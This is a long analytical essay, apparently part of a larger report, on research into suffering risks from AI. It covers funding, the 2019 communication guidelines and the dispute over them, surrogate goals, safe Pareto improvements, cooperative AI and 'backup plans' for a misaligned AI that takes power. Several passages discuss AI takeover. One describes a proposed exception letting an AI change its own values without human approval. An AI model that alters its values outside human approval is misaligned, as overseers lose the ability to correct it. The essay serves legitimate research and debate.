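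In November 2026 the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed nine staff, six of them researchers. CLR also had four research affiliates, who work largely on their own, and eight people had held summer fellowships that year. Only two of the six researchers did conceptual work, which includes safe Pareto improvements, the general version of surrogate goals. In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR wrote that this work was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It responded with a four-week online course in the subject, which also tested the fit of people who might want a research job.

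A group that lacked only money would have less need to train its own candidates. Many people in AI safety say the wider field is also short of talent. When its leaders met in February 2026, they broadly agreed that talent was scarcer than funding.

Still, years of modest funding can cause a shortage of applicants that later looks like a lack of interest. A researcher who specialises in s-risks has very few possible employers, and the largest of them has had a funding crisis, expiring contracts and several changes of leadership within four years. Someone choosing a career might reasonably prefer alignment for the job security.

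### Rankings and surveys

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, influences which problems young researchers take up. According to the EA Forum's *S-risk* page, it rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that closer study might show them to be a top global problem. It reorganised its list in June 2025, and *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours considered more speculative but possibly critical as AI develops. They were still there in November 2026, along with gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds.

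It is hard to say whether this was a demotion, because both labels mean roughly that s-risks could be very important and that nobody knows enough about them yet.

In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours archive had 194 items under AI and 11 under s-risks. Nine of the 11 were podcast episodes, including one about feeding the world through a nuclear winter, and only the problem profile had s-risks in its title. Five of the 11 dated from 2025 or 2026, so interest may be growing from a very low base.

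The profile is better evidence of considered judgement than the ranking, because it gives reasons. 80,000 Hours recommends working on s-risks only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top problems. It also concentrates on extinction partly because it guesses that worse outcomes are much less likely. The low ranking therefore depends partly on a guess about likelihood, which 80,000 Hours says is hard to know because research on s-risks is so neglected.

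Direct survey evidence about s-risks is scarce. The organisers of the February 2026 meeting surveyed attendees, and the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 per cent to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't ask separately about outcomes worse than extinction, so the answers, like a single p(doom), don't show how likely respondents thought those outcomes were.

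The answers about resources are more informative. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they also wanted slightly less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours had moved in the same direction in 2025, when it put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. A lasting dictatorship is one way to get what Gloor called "controlled AI gone bad", so part of the suffering-focused worry has gained support, though mostly as a worry about power. The guests at the meeting were not a random sample. One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen them partly for their outlook and had circulated memos arguing that preventing such power grabs should be a priority. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

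### The charge in 2026

Suffering-focused writers repeated the charge of neglect in 2026, this time against AI governance (the laws, institutions and company policies that control how people develop and use AI). One paper calls large-scale suffering caused by AI a "moral blind spot". It names human misuse and misaligned AI as possible causes, but most emphasizes a third, uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows values in which preventing suffering has no priority. On this view, aligning an AI with present-day society could make permanent the treatment of farmed animals, or something like it.

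Baumann blamed missing commercial incentives, whereas the new paper blames society's values. If Baumann is right, a regulator could fix much of the problem by requiring the precautions, but if the paper is right, the regulator probably overlooks the problem too.

A second proposal calls for a field of suffering-focused AI governance. Its proponents grant that AI governance already deals with safety, security, democracy and existential risk, but say that suffering has had comparatively little attention. They would review existing proposals to see which would also reduce suffering and how to change the others so that they do. Mainstream groups already support many of the measures they have in mind, such as better monitoring of AI systems and more international cooperation.

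That overlap makes neglect harder to measure. A treaty against AI-assisted torture and a treaty against AI-assisted coups might contain much the same inspections. If governments adopted the second for reasons of national security, they would reduce some s-risks without mentioning suffering, and counting how often policy papers use the word would miss this. The new charge is strongest where there is no overlap, above all on animals and on artificial minds that might suffer, since a government could make AI secure, democratic and obedient and still do nothing for either.

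### Low funding as a judgement of tractability

Defenders of the mainstream can accept all these numbers and reply that the work gets little money because there is little useful work to fund. 80,000 Hours said roughly this when it cited the lack of good opportunities, and Christiano had estimated that the available measures were perhaps a tenth as effective as alignment work. Open Philanthropy may have agreed, but its published reasons for ambivalence in 2019 don't include this argument.

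80,000 Hours estimates, in a profile first published in 2022, that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, it puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. The ratio is at least 20 to 1, but whether that counts as neglect depends on what the ratio should be.

If every doubling of the people working on a risk removes a fixed fraction of it, researchers are best divided in proportion to the product of how likely each risk is, how bad it would be, and what fraction a doubling removes. If s-risks are 100 times less likely than extinction and a doubling removes a tenth as large a fraction, then 20 extinction researchers for every s-risk researcher is the right ratio for someone who thinks an s-risk would be 50 times as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks it would be 1,000 times as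 bad should want equal numbers, and would consider s-risks severely neglected. Someone who thinks it would be twice as bad should want a ratio of 500 to 1, and would think the field already had too many s-risk researchers.

CLR's recent work gives the tractability reply some support. One of its research programmes develops ways to judge whether a measure against s-risks would work or backfire, because many intuitive approaches could have unintended effects. Its proposals for AI companies on safe Pareto improvements were still drafts in late 2025. When CLR discussed them at a workshop in February 2026, outsiders advised it, among other things, to clarify the underlying concepts further. A company that wanted to adopt a precaution against s-risks that year would have had trouble finding one ready to use.

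But usable measures would also be scarce if hardly anyone had looked for them. Alignment research had few practical techniques to offer when MIRI was young, and donors funded it anyway. Even Christiano favoured research into new measures. The tractability reply is therefore a better argument against funding a particular fail-safe measure than against funding the search for one.

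## The 2019 communication guidelines and the norm of cooperation

In the 2017 debate on LessWrong, Christiano proposed that everyone do a little of the easiest work on s-risks, and that the suffering-focused side do fewer things that made the world's destruction more likely. Two years later, each side wrote guidelines along similar lines. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) advised suffering-focused authors on how to discuss the long-term future, and *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) gave matching advice to the extinction-focused side. Both documents cover what people write and say, so they affect research and funding only indirectly.

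### Reasons to cooperate

Suffering-focused writers had favoured cooperation for years. Brian Tomasik, whom Gloor credited with the idea behind fail-safe measures, published "Gains from Trade through Compromise" in 2013 and "Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems" in 2014. EAF's guidelines recommend both essays, and Beckstead recommended the second to extinction-focused authors.

Compromise is worthwhile when one side can help the other a lot by giving up a little. Suppose a suffering-focused author can write an essay on why the future will probably be bad, worth 10 points by the author's values, or one on practical ways to reduce s-risks, worth 9. By the values of extinction-focused people, the pessimistic essay is a loss of 50 points, because it might turn readers against preventing extinction, while the practical one does no harm. By writing the practical essay, the author gives up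 1 point and saves them 50. If an extinction-focused editor then adds a passage on s-risks to a popular guide, giving up 1 point to gain the author's side 20, the author's side ends up 19 points better off and the editor's side 49.

Vollmer and colleagues thought the real situation was much like this. They expected practical articles to do about as much good as theoretical ones, since plenty of theoretical ones already existed. In return they hoped for regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, better access to large donors, and advice from senior people in the field.

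They also had reasons that didn't depend on getting anything back. Common-sense morality forbids violence and sabotage, and they thought that even determined consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should be cooperative and trustworthy. They also mentioned Caspar Oesterheld's more exotic argument from decision theory. In a large enough universe, many people may reason alike but have different values. When one of them decides to respect the others' values, that is evidence that the others are deciding the same way.

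Hostile acts would probably also fail by suffering-focused standards. Vollmer and colleagues thought an attempt to cause extinction was very likely to fail or backfire and would plausibly increase suffering. It would also ruin the group's reputation. Alignment researchers would shut suffering-focused people out of their networks, and if the group became despised, "any future work would be impossible".

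That last worry was especially relevant to fail-safe measures, because only the people who design an AI can give it a backup goal, whereas anyone can publish a moral essay.

### The three beliefs

EAF's guidelines are meant to keep one combination of beliefs, abbreviated as NNT, rare. A person with this combination believes that the future, on its current course, will probably contain more disvalue than value. They also believe they should always do what seems best by their own values, even against common sense and the wishes of nearly everyone else. And they take ideas seriously, which means they act on their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to do so.

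Each belief is fairly safe without the others. A pessimist who respects common-sense morality will not try to end the world, and neither will a reckless optimist. Someone with all three beliefs might, although Vollmer and colleagues noted that this would also depend on the person's other beliefs.

EAF already argued against reckless forms of consequentialism, and it did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it considered central to effective altruism. The remaining concern was pessimism, so the guidelines ask authors to promote it less.

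Suppose one reader in ten holds each of the three beliefs, independently of the others. Then one reader in a thousand holds all three, and halving the number of pessimists halves the number of dangerous readers. But if nearly all effective altruists take ideas seriously, the figure among them is closer to one in a hundred, which would explain why EAF worried about writing that most people would never act on.

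Both documents also recommend Nick Bostrom's work on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take a drastic step alone, the decision falls to whoever is most mistaken about it. If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the step would do good, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will do so.

The pessimism that the guidelines discouraged might be correct. Vollmer and colleagues noted that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected the long-term future to be very positive. The best case for working on s-risks therefore rested on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people did such work. This makes the request easier to follow for most of those researchers, but not for the ones who really are pessimists. David Althaus, one of the document's four authors, had himself argued for pessimism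 on LessWrong in 2017, and under the guidelines he would have been expected to add the best opposing arguments.

### EAF's advice to suffering-focused authors

The guidelines cover blogs, social media, talks and meetups as well as books and scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues advised writers to consider, before publishing, whether anyone could come away thinking it might be good to cause human extinction or disrupt efforts to prevent it. They also advised considering what someone might conclude from a garbled second-hand version. If a text is mainly about such ideas, they asked the writer to reconsider publishing it. They suggested circulating such texts privately among researchers, and wrote that EAF had raised awareness of s-risks this way.

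Vollmer and colleagues asked authors who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions to "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the case against their own position. The suggested reading includes Beckstead's dissertation on the importance of the far future and Carl Shulman's essay on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, the question he had debated with cousin_it. The guidelines also advise using graphic descriptions of suffering only where the argument needs them, since such passages can prompt rash decisions and make particular disasters seem more likely than they are. Vollmer and colleagues told authors to choose honesty where it conflicted with cooperation.

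The two documents use nearly identical wording on violence. Both state that people who commit or advocate severe violence that plainly violates common-sense ethics are not welcome in the community, whatever good they hope to do. Beckstead supplied examples for both documents. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause falls under the rule, but stealing a laptop for the same purpose doesn't, because it involves no violence. Beckstead still considered many of the acts outside the rule wrong. EAF wrote that it knew of no actual cases of wrongful aggression.

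### Beckstead's advice to the extinction-focused side

Beckstead was writing mainly for organisations that promote longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a leading priority. His document's listed endorsers are MIRI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, Bostrom, Shulman, and the Oxford philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord. Two Oxford institutes that EAF had hoped would adopt the advice, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, are not listed. Torges wrote in a message that the Global Priorities Institute had reservations related to its academic position. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, but the document lists him as an individual.

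Beckstead asked authors to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a bad future. His examples were flawed cultures that persist, some failures of AI alignment, conflict involving advanced AI, and a single world power with poor principles. He also asked authors to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers would dispute, such as the belief that the existence of many happy generations is very valuable, and to mention ways of improving the future other than preventing extinction. He advised anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism to consider asking Vollmer, Gloor or someone else who knew the s-risk perspective for comments.

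One recommendation that bears directly on worst-case AI safety is that authors should, where appropriate, highlight ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as "approaches to AI alignment that are optimized for reducing harm". Beckstead put this in bold and explained that it was especially important to EAF.

Beckstead attached three conditions. The author had to feel comfortable with the idea and think that mentioning it would plausibly help. The audience had to be receptive, for instance because it was unusually open to strange ideas. The author also had to follow EAF's guidelines. Later in the document, he warned authors against voicing support for proposals they found unpromising, citing work that didn't deserve to be cited, or treating ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be.

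### What this meant for fail-safe measures

MIRI and Open Philanthropy endorsed the 2019 guidelines, which encouraged people to mention alignment work designed to limit harm. This endorsement is among the closest things on record to institutional approval of the aim behind fail-safe measures. MIRI had little to concede, since Yudkowsky had already publicly recommended that designers keep an AI far from outcomes worse than death.

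The approval didn't extend to any particular measure. A researcher who thought an AI would remove its own backup goal had no reason to praise backup goals, and under Beckstead's advice should not have praised them out of politeness. The guidelines also didn't require anyone to study the proposals before deciding they were unpromising. They could help a fail-safe idea that people avoided because it sounded gloomy or came from an unfamiliar group, but not one that people thought wouldn't work.

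By 2019 many of the original proposals were in that position even among their supporters. Gloor, another of the four people who wrote EAF's guidelines, had said in 2018 that most of his 2016 ideas were inapplicable. EAF chose the background reading in Beckstead's document. Its four recommendations omit Gloor's report on fail-safe measures but include his 2017 article with Sotala, so a diligent reader would still have come across the backup goal.

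EAF's advice had mixed effects on writing about fail-safe measures. These measures are practical ways to reduce s-risks, which Vollmer and colleagues wanted authors to write about, but it is hard to explain why anyone needs them without describing how an attempt at alignment could end in something worse than extinction. Gloor's worry that partial success might be worse than failure is especially awkward, because a reader could take it as a reason to interfere with alignment research. An author who followed the guidelines closely would describe the measure in detail and say less about the near miss it was meant to prevent, even though that near miss was much of the reason to want the measure.

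The conditions also make later silence harder to interpret. An extinction-focused author who accepted Beckstead's advice and never mentioned backup goals might have thought the goals unworkable, the audience unsuitable or the subject uncomfortable. Praise from such an author would be more informative, since the guidelines discouraged praise out of courtesy.

### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, had worked as a researcher at FRI and was still affiliated with it when Torges showed him both documents on 18 July 2019. Eleven days later he proposed that FRI remove him from its website. In an essay published that October, Knutsson (2019) accused effective altruist organisations of using money and private coordination to influence which moral ideas people discussed.

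He objected first to the secrecy. Beckstead had not intended his document for publication, and readers needed permission to share either document. Both Open Philanthropy and EAF said they were committed to openness.

Knutsson also thought the guidelines suppressed debate. He understood that they bound people EAF employed or funded, and EAF also promoted them to university researchers. He wrote that he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

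His main example was his own paper, "The World Destruction Argument". Critics of negative utilitarianism often object, as Bensinger did, that it would favour destroying the world. Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would favour killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that increased total well-being. On 26 July, after a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't pursue it.

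Knutsson gave two more cases. Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from publishing a forum post that quoted the paper if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges contacted a philosophy professor after hearing that the professor would argue in a seminar that extinction might be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges had said.

None of this stopped a publication, and the message to the professor may have been harmless. But the incidents show that EAF applied its advice to academic philosophy, and a polite suggestion is harder to ignore when it comes from a possible funder. The request about the title also hurt the debate. Extinction-focused writers could keep objecting that negative utilitarians would destroy the world, while EAF was nudging the person who had a direct reply to make that reply less conspicuous.

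The most serious charge was about Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to EAF, which Beckstead had investigated and which came in the same month. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, and he asked whether the grant was partly meant to silence pessimistic views. He pointed out that the other document encouraged authors to cite Beckstead's dissertation and work by several of Beckstead's colleagues.

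He didn't believe that fear of violence was the whole explanation. He argued that people who think the far future is overwhelmingly important could also find reasons to kill, yet nobody had asked them to promote their views less. He suspected that Beckstead and others exaggerated the danger partly to weaken rival moral views.

Knutsson acknowledged that he didn't have conclusive evidence for everything he suspected, and he didn't accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He hadn't asked most of the people he criticised for comment before publishing, partly because he didn't expect honest answers and partly because he was concerned for his safety. He had access only to the September version of EAF's guidelines and thought the July version might have been more strongly worded.

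He also recalled an attempt at compromise some years before, when, if he remembered correctly, Gloor and MacAskill had discussed whether effective altruists should adopt the view that suffering matters two or three times as much as happiness. He didn't know whether they had agreed on anything, but thought nobody should settle such questions behind the scenes. People with different values can sensibly trade favours, but if they bargain over a moral view, they end up with one that nobody reached by weighing the arguments. The 2019 guidelines fell somewhere between the two, since they asked authors to change what they emphasised but not what they believed.

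### The replies

At the end of October, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended, openly or implicitly, on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced what EAF wrote. By his account, a communications officer answered twice that the organisation had nothing to add beyond its page about the grant. Knutsson (2019) put similar questions to Torges, who first replied that he couldn't share further information and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson. Knutsson summarised these replies instead of quoting them because neither organisation had told him whether he could quote them.

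Public documents answer some of his questions. The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) guidelines credit Beckstead with the examples about violence, so he contributed to the text, though this doesn't show that he shaped the passages on pessimism. In its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Open Philanthropy's page described the grant as partly a way to encourage more emphasis on shared objectives.

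A connection between the guidelines and the money is therefore documented, but there is no proof that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of funding. The only evidence for such a condition is Knutsson's impression of one conversation, and the refusal to answer neither confirms nor refutes it. The innocent explanation is also plausible, since a funder worried about careless communication would be more willing to support a group that had adopted rules against it.

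EAF published both documents in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay. It explained that some community members had asked for transparency and that it agreed with them. Its list of mistakes for that year included not seeking feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and not publishing the guidelines sooner.

### Whether the duties were equal

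A commenter on EAF's EA Forum announcement argued that the guidelines asked more of suffering-focused authors than of extinction-focused ones. Beckstead asked extinction-focused authors to mention flawed futures and s-risks, which a classical utilitarian should already consider terrible. EAF asked suffering-focused authors to cite arguments against their own moral views and to soften their arguments against the other side's. The commenter thought this could be a good deal for someone who mainly wanted more work on s-risks, but a loss for someone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

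The announcement's author replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's concerns. The author added that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that EAF's recent workshops and drafts had received far more engagement than its earlier moral writing. The commenter accepted much of this and granted that the arrangement might be fair anyway, but still thought the two sides had to do different things.

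The texts partly support the commenter. Beckstead did ask authors to flag the moral assumptions that suffering-focused people reject, and his reading list includes work by Gloor that defends a different set of priorities. But he didn't ask them to present the best arguments against those assumptions or to note how many reasonable people reject them, whereas EAF asked its own side to do both.

Stricter rules for pessimists are fair if pessimistic essays are much more likely to inspire violence, but not if Knutsson was right that utilitarian writing about a vast and happy future carries a similar risk. Neither document offers evidence on how often readers of either kind of writing come to favour violence.

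The commenter also asked whether EAF would discourage someone from arguing that people should work on causes other than extinction risk, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. The EAF author replied that the first seemed fine, but that the second might inspire riskier content, depending on how it was framed. The guidelines therefore still allowed honest disagreement about priorities, though this became clear only when someone asked.

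The same commenter suggested that it might be best to have two organisations, one that researched s-risks and emphasised moral uncertainty, and another that promoted suffering-focused views. Suffering-focused work now has two main organisations, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

### What cooperation produced

The most visible result of this effort at reconciliation was EAF's May 2019 workshop for researchers from the leading laboratories and institutes. Torges told Knutsson that Beckstead had invited some of the guests. The workshop took place after EAF had begun writing its guidelines but before Beckstead finished his, so it can't have resulted from the finished agreement.

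EAF also held a two-day workshop in Berlin that March for junior researchers and a three-day one near London in November for both junior and more experienced people. It shared nine unpublished articles and working papers with participants over the year. This fitted its advice to circulate sensitive material privately, but it also gave outsiders less to read and criticise.

EAF reported that guests found the May event about four times as valuable as their usual work. This figure is a weighted geometric mean of their answers, which limits the influence of a few enthusiastic guests. If one guest answers 1 and another 16, the unweighted geometric mean is 4, while the ordinary average is 8.5. The method can't correct for how Beckstead and EAF chose the guests, and the answers don't cover what the guests worked on afterwards.

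EAF reported that its workshops had led several researchers to become more involved in work relevant to s-risks, but it didn't name them or say what they had studied. Its own research that year was mainly about conflict between AI systems, so these researchers may never have worked on a fail-safe measure.

Cooperation also gave EAF some influence over what newcomers read. Torges wrote to Knutsson that EAF had commented on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. He expected this to be worth more than the pessimistic writing EAF was giving up, because far more people would read those texts.

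Contact between the groups continued after the merger that created the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its review of 2020, CLR listed talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and four academic centres, including the Future of Humanity Institute. Such invitations show only modest acceptance, but EAF had feared that mistrust would shut its researchers out of these places.

### Whether the guidelines still apply

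EAF promised to review the arrangement at the end of 2020 and to change the guidelines or, in the worst case, drop them. It is unclear whether the review took place or whether either document is still in force.

Some of CLR's later writing is consistent with the advice. Its introductory guide concentrates on how to reduce s-risks and says the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction. CLR may simply believe this, so the wording doesn't show that anyone was following the advice. Other suffering-focused writers have been less reserved. The 2026 paper that called AI-caused suffering a "moral blind spot" openly argues that even a well-aligned AI could make present cruelties permanent. EAF had never claimed to speak for the whole suffering-focused community, and it could not hold authors outside its staff and grantees to the agreement.

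## Theory and research programmes: which ideas can be traced into mainstream work

The 2019 guidelines encouraged extinction-focused authors to mention alignment ideas designed to limit harm. By 2026 several mainstream research programmes resembled the suffering-focused proposals, but similar ideas can arise independently, as Yudkowsky's decoy and Baumann's surrogate goal apparently did.

A stricter test uses four grades. The strongest is cited descent, which requires a later work to name the suffering-focused source in its references or acknowledgements. The second is movement of people or money, when a researcher carries an idea from one group to another or a funder on one side pays for work on the other. The third is independent arrival, when someone reached a similar idea for other reasons, and the last is no trace. An idea can earn more than one grade, and a paper by CLR's own staff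 counts as absorption only to the extent that other people publish, fund or use it.

### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. EAF's research agenda, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives a numerical example in which a threatener demands resources from a target, who can give in or refuse. In each cell below, the target's score comes first.

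| | Threat to true goal | Threat to surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The target hands the decision to a representative who dislikes damage to the surrogate goal as much as damage to the true one, scoring both at −10, and so is as likely to give in as before. The threatener loses 1.9 points by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal and 2 points by carrying out one against the true goal, so a rational threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. If the representative refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses nothing it cares about.

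Caspar Oesterheld, who had proposed surrogate goals, developed a more general theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change safe if it is certain to be a Pareto improvement however the players' representatives would have played the original game, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome is. Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game the players tell their representatives to play instead, and Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) the outcomes the representatives reach in each. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) is certain to hold for every player, where u is the player's own score.

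The main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only its leader. A country with an army gets 5 points against a country without one, which gets −5, so both would normally send armies. They then only have to choose whether to demand the desert, which gives the following game, with Aliceland's score first.

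| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a war. Without armies, the scores would be the same, except that two conflicting demands would give each country 1 point.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative. Before the representatives start, the two parliaments agree to send no armies and tell them to treat conflicting demands as if each country still lost 3 points. The representatives now face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 point instead of −3. Every other result stays the same.

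In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and war would break out one time in 16. The agreement would then raise each country's average score from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the agreement helps them if war is likely and leaves them no worse off if it isn't.

The representatives have to fear a war that can't happen because, if they knew the real scores, demanding would always beat refraining, by 1 to 0 or by 2 to 1. Both would demand, and each country would get 1 point. This is peaceful, but it isn't a safe improvement. Without the deal, Aliceland would get 2 points if Bobbesia backed down, so Aliceland would refuse the deal if it expected that.

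### When the other side would accept

Neither country will leave its army at home unless the other has to as well. Each parliament can instruct its representative to follow the plan if the other side's instruction is identical, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. A country that departs from the plan then gets at most 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* proves that players can sustain any safe Pareto improvement this way, provided that the original game guarantees each of them at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent.

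The countries also have to believe that their representatives will play the new game as they would have played the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are mild, but they are harder to apply to a human negotiator, who might struggle to treat a harmless disagreement as a war, than to software whose goal its owner can set and others can inspect.

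There may be several safe improvements to choose from. Suppose that in one version, if the two countries made conflicting demands without armies, Aliceland would take the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia wouldn't, so they would then have to bargain over which version to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever version the other side proposes, because in bargaining games like this one every version removes the war.

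A more serious worry is that people may ask for more if they know that failed negotiations will do little harm. In its current agenda for this research, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The other side will want some assurance that taking part won't lead to higher demands. According to the agenda, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part. But the result requires agents to verify how the others would have acted in circumstances that never arose, and it depends on how each agent expects opponents who opt out to behave.

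Later work has made the theory more widely applicable. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players choose meaningless tokens that they have agreed in advance to translate into real actions and payments. In one version of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, this turns every score v into 0.5v + 2.5. The best score stays at 5 and all the others rise, with a crash giving each driver −2 instead of −9. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's methods found safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did.

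### How far surrogate goals have travelled

Surrogate goals clearly qualify as cited descent. In their acknowledgements, Oesterheld and Conitzer say that Oesterheld did some early work on the topic at FRI, and they thank Baumann, Gloor, Tomasik and Daniel. The US National Science Foundation supported their paper, and a mainstream conference on multi-agent systems published a shorter version. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites Baumann's post and Clifton's agenda, and a fellowship for research on existential risk from AI funded Oesterheld's part of the work. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tests the idea on language models, also credits Baumann.

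Oesterheld also took the idea from FRI into academic computer science, where he found funders who had no special concern with suffering. The group working on it is still small. Oesterheld worked on at least three of these papers, and all three people who wrote the paper on program games were at CLR.

AI companies are a harder audience, and CLR is still writing a "pitch" to persuade them not to rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. It expects advanced AIs to use such improvements by default, but thinks early systems or their developers might make commitments that hinder their use.

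CLR gives the example of a developer that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no one would be left to approve it. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. It expects the exception to add very little risk of misalignment, but a safety team may be reluctant to let an AI rewrite its own values under any conditions. Backup goals had a similar problem, because they required an AI to change its goal at the right moment and only then.

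### Research on conflict between AIs

Clifton's agenda covers much more than surrogate goals. It is about how to prevent "cooperation failures" between powerful AI systems or people who use them, including wars, coercion, and situations in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It draws on research into why rational states go to war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 points, each would lose 20 points by fighting, and both agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If they fight, they can expect 40 and 20 points. If they let a trusted simulation pick the winner with the same odds, they can expect 60 and 40.

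The agenda's introduction presents this as part of making AI "safe and beneficial to sentient life" and doesn't mention s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses them openly in the preface it posted on LessWrong in December 2019, where it says it chose the topic because threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The preface also describes the agenda as a standalone document for people working on AI safety, with academics as a second audience, and argues that the questions matter under many moral views.

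Some of the original concern remains in the agenda's technical questions. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI's practical objectives, such as destroying its equipment, from threats against what its human overseer ultimately values. The second kind might be much worse, he notes, and he asks what would lead a threatener to choose the first. He also asks whether a misaligned AI is more likely to be a near miss or to have goals far from human ones.

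A reader of the preface asked whether concern about s-risks led to different technical goals. The writer replied that it certainly changed which problems came first, and that people worried about s-risks might be more alert to the dangers of some alignment work, such as near misses. For this agenda, though, the writer had looked for topics that were both especially important for s-risks and valuable to people with other priorities.

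The agenda had a mixed reception in Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*. The summariser was excited about its focus on cooperation. The accompanying opinion was that the agenda made sense for people who thought s-risks far outweighed extinction, because an amoral AI would have no particular reason to make people suffer and conflict was the most plausible cause of such suffering. People who did not hold that view would likely do more good through other technical safety work. After a reader objected that some of the questions also mattered for ordinary safety work, the newsletter's writer added that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research. Christiano had taken much the same position in 2017.

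A larger field called cooperative AI developed soon afterwards. It studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* presents the problem as one of agents who could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. It reports that a paper co-authored by Allan Dafoe led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation.

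When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reviewed its own research on multi-agent systems, it listed the cooperative AI agenda as an example of work "motivated by considerations other than s-risks". CLR had more reason than most to claim some credit for the agenda, so this is good evidence that the agenda arose independently of concerns about s-risks.

The Swiss funder now called Macroscopic Ventures, which is affiliated with CLR, gave the Cooperative AI Foundation its initial $15 million. The foundation later helped pay for CLR's experiments on spite. The foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts the risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and its many authors include Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer. The field's founders had their own reasons for studying cooperation, but people and money from the suffering-focused side then helped it grow.

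### Making a misaligned AI less bad

In *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects hosted by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden revived the question behind Gloor's 2016 report. Finnveden asked which kind of misaligned AI people would prefer if alignment failed and such an AI took power, and how they could make that kind more likely. Finnveden called this work "backup plans".

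In a backup plan, developers try to give the AI a better character from the start, in case they fail to give it the right values. Unlike a backup goal, this doesn't depend on a safety check.

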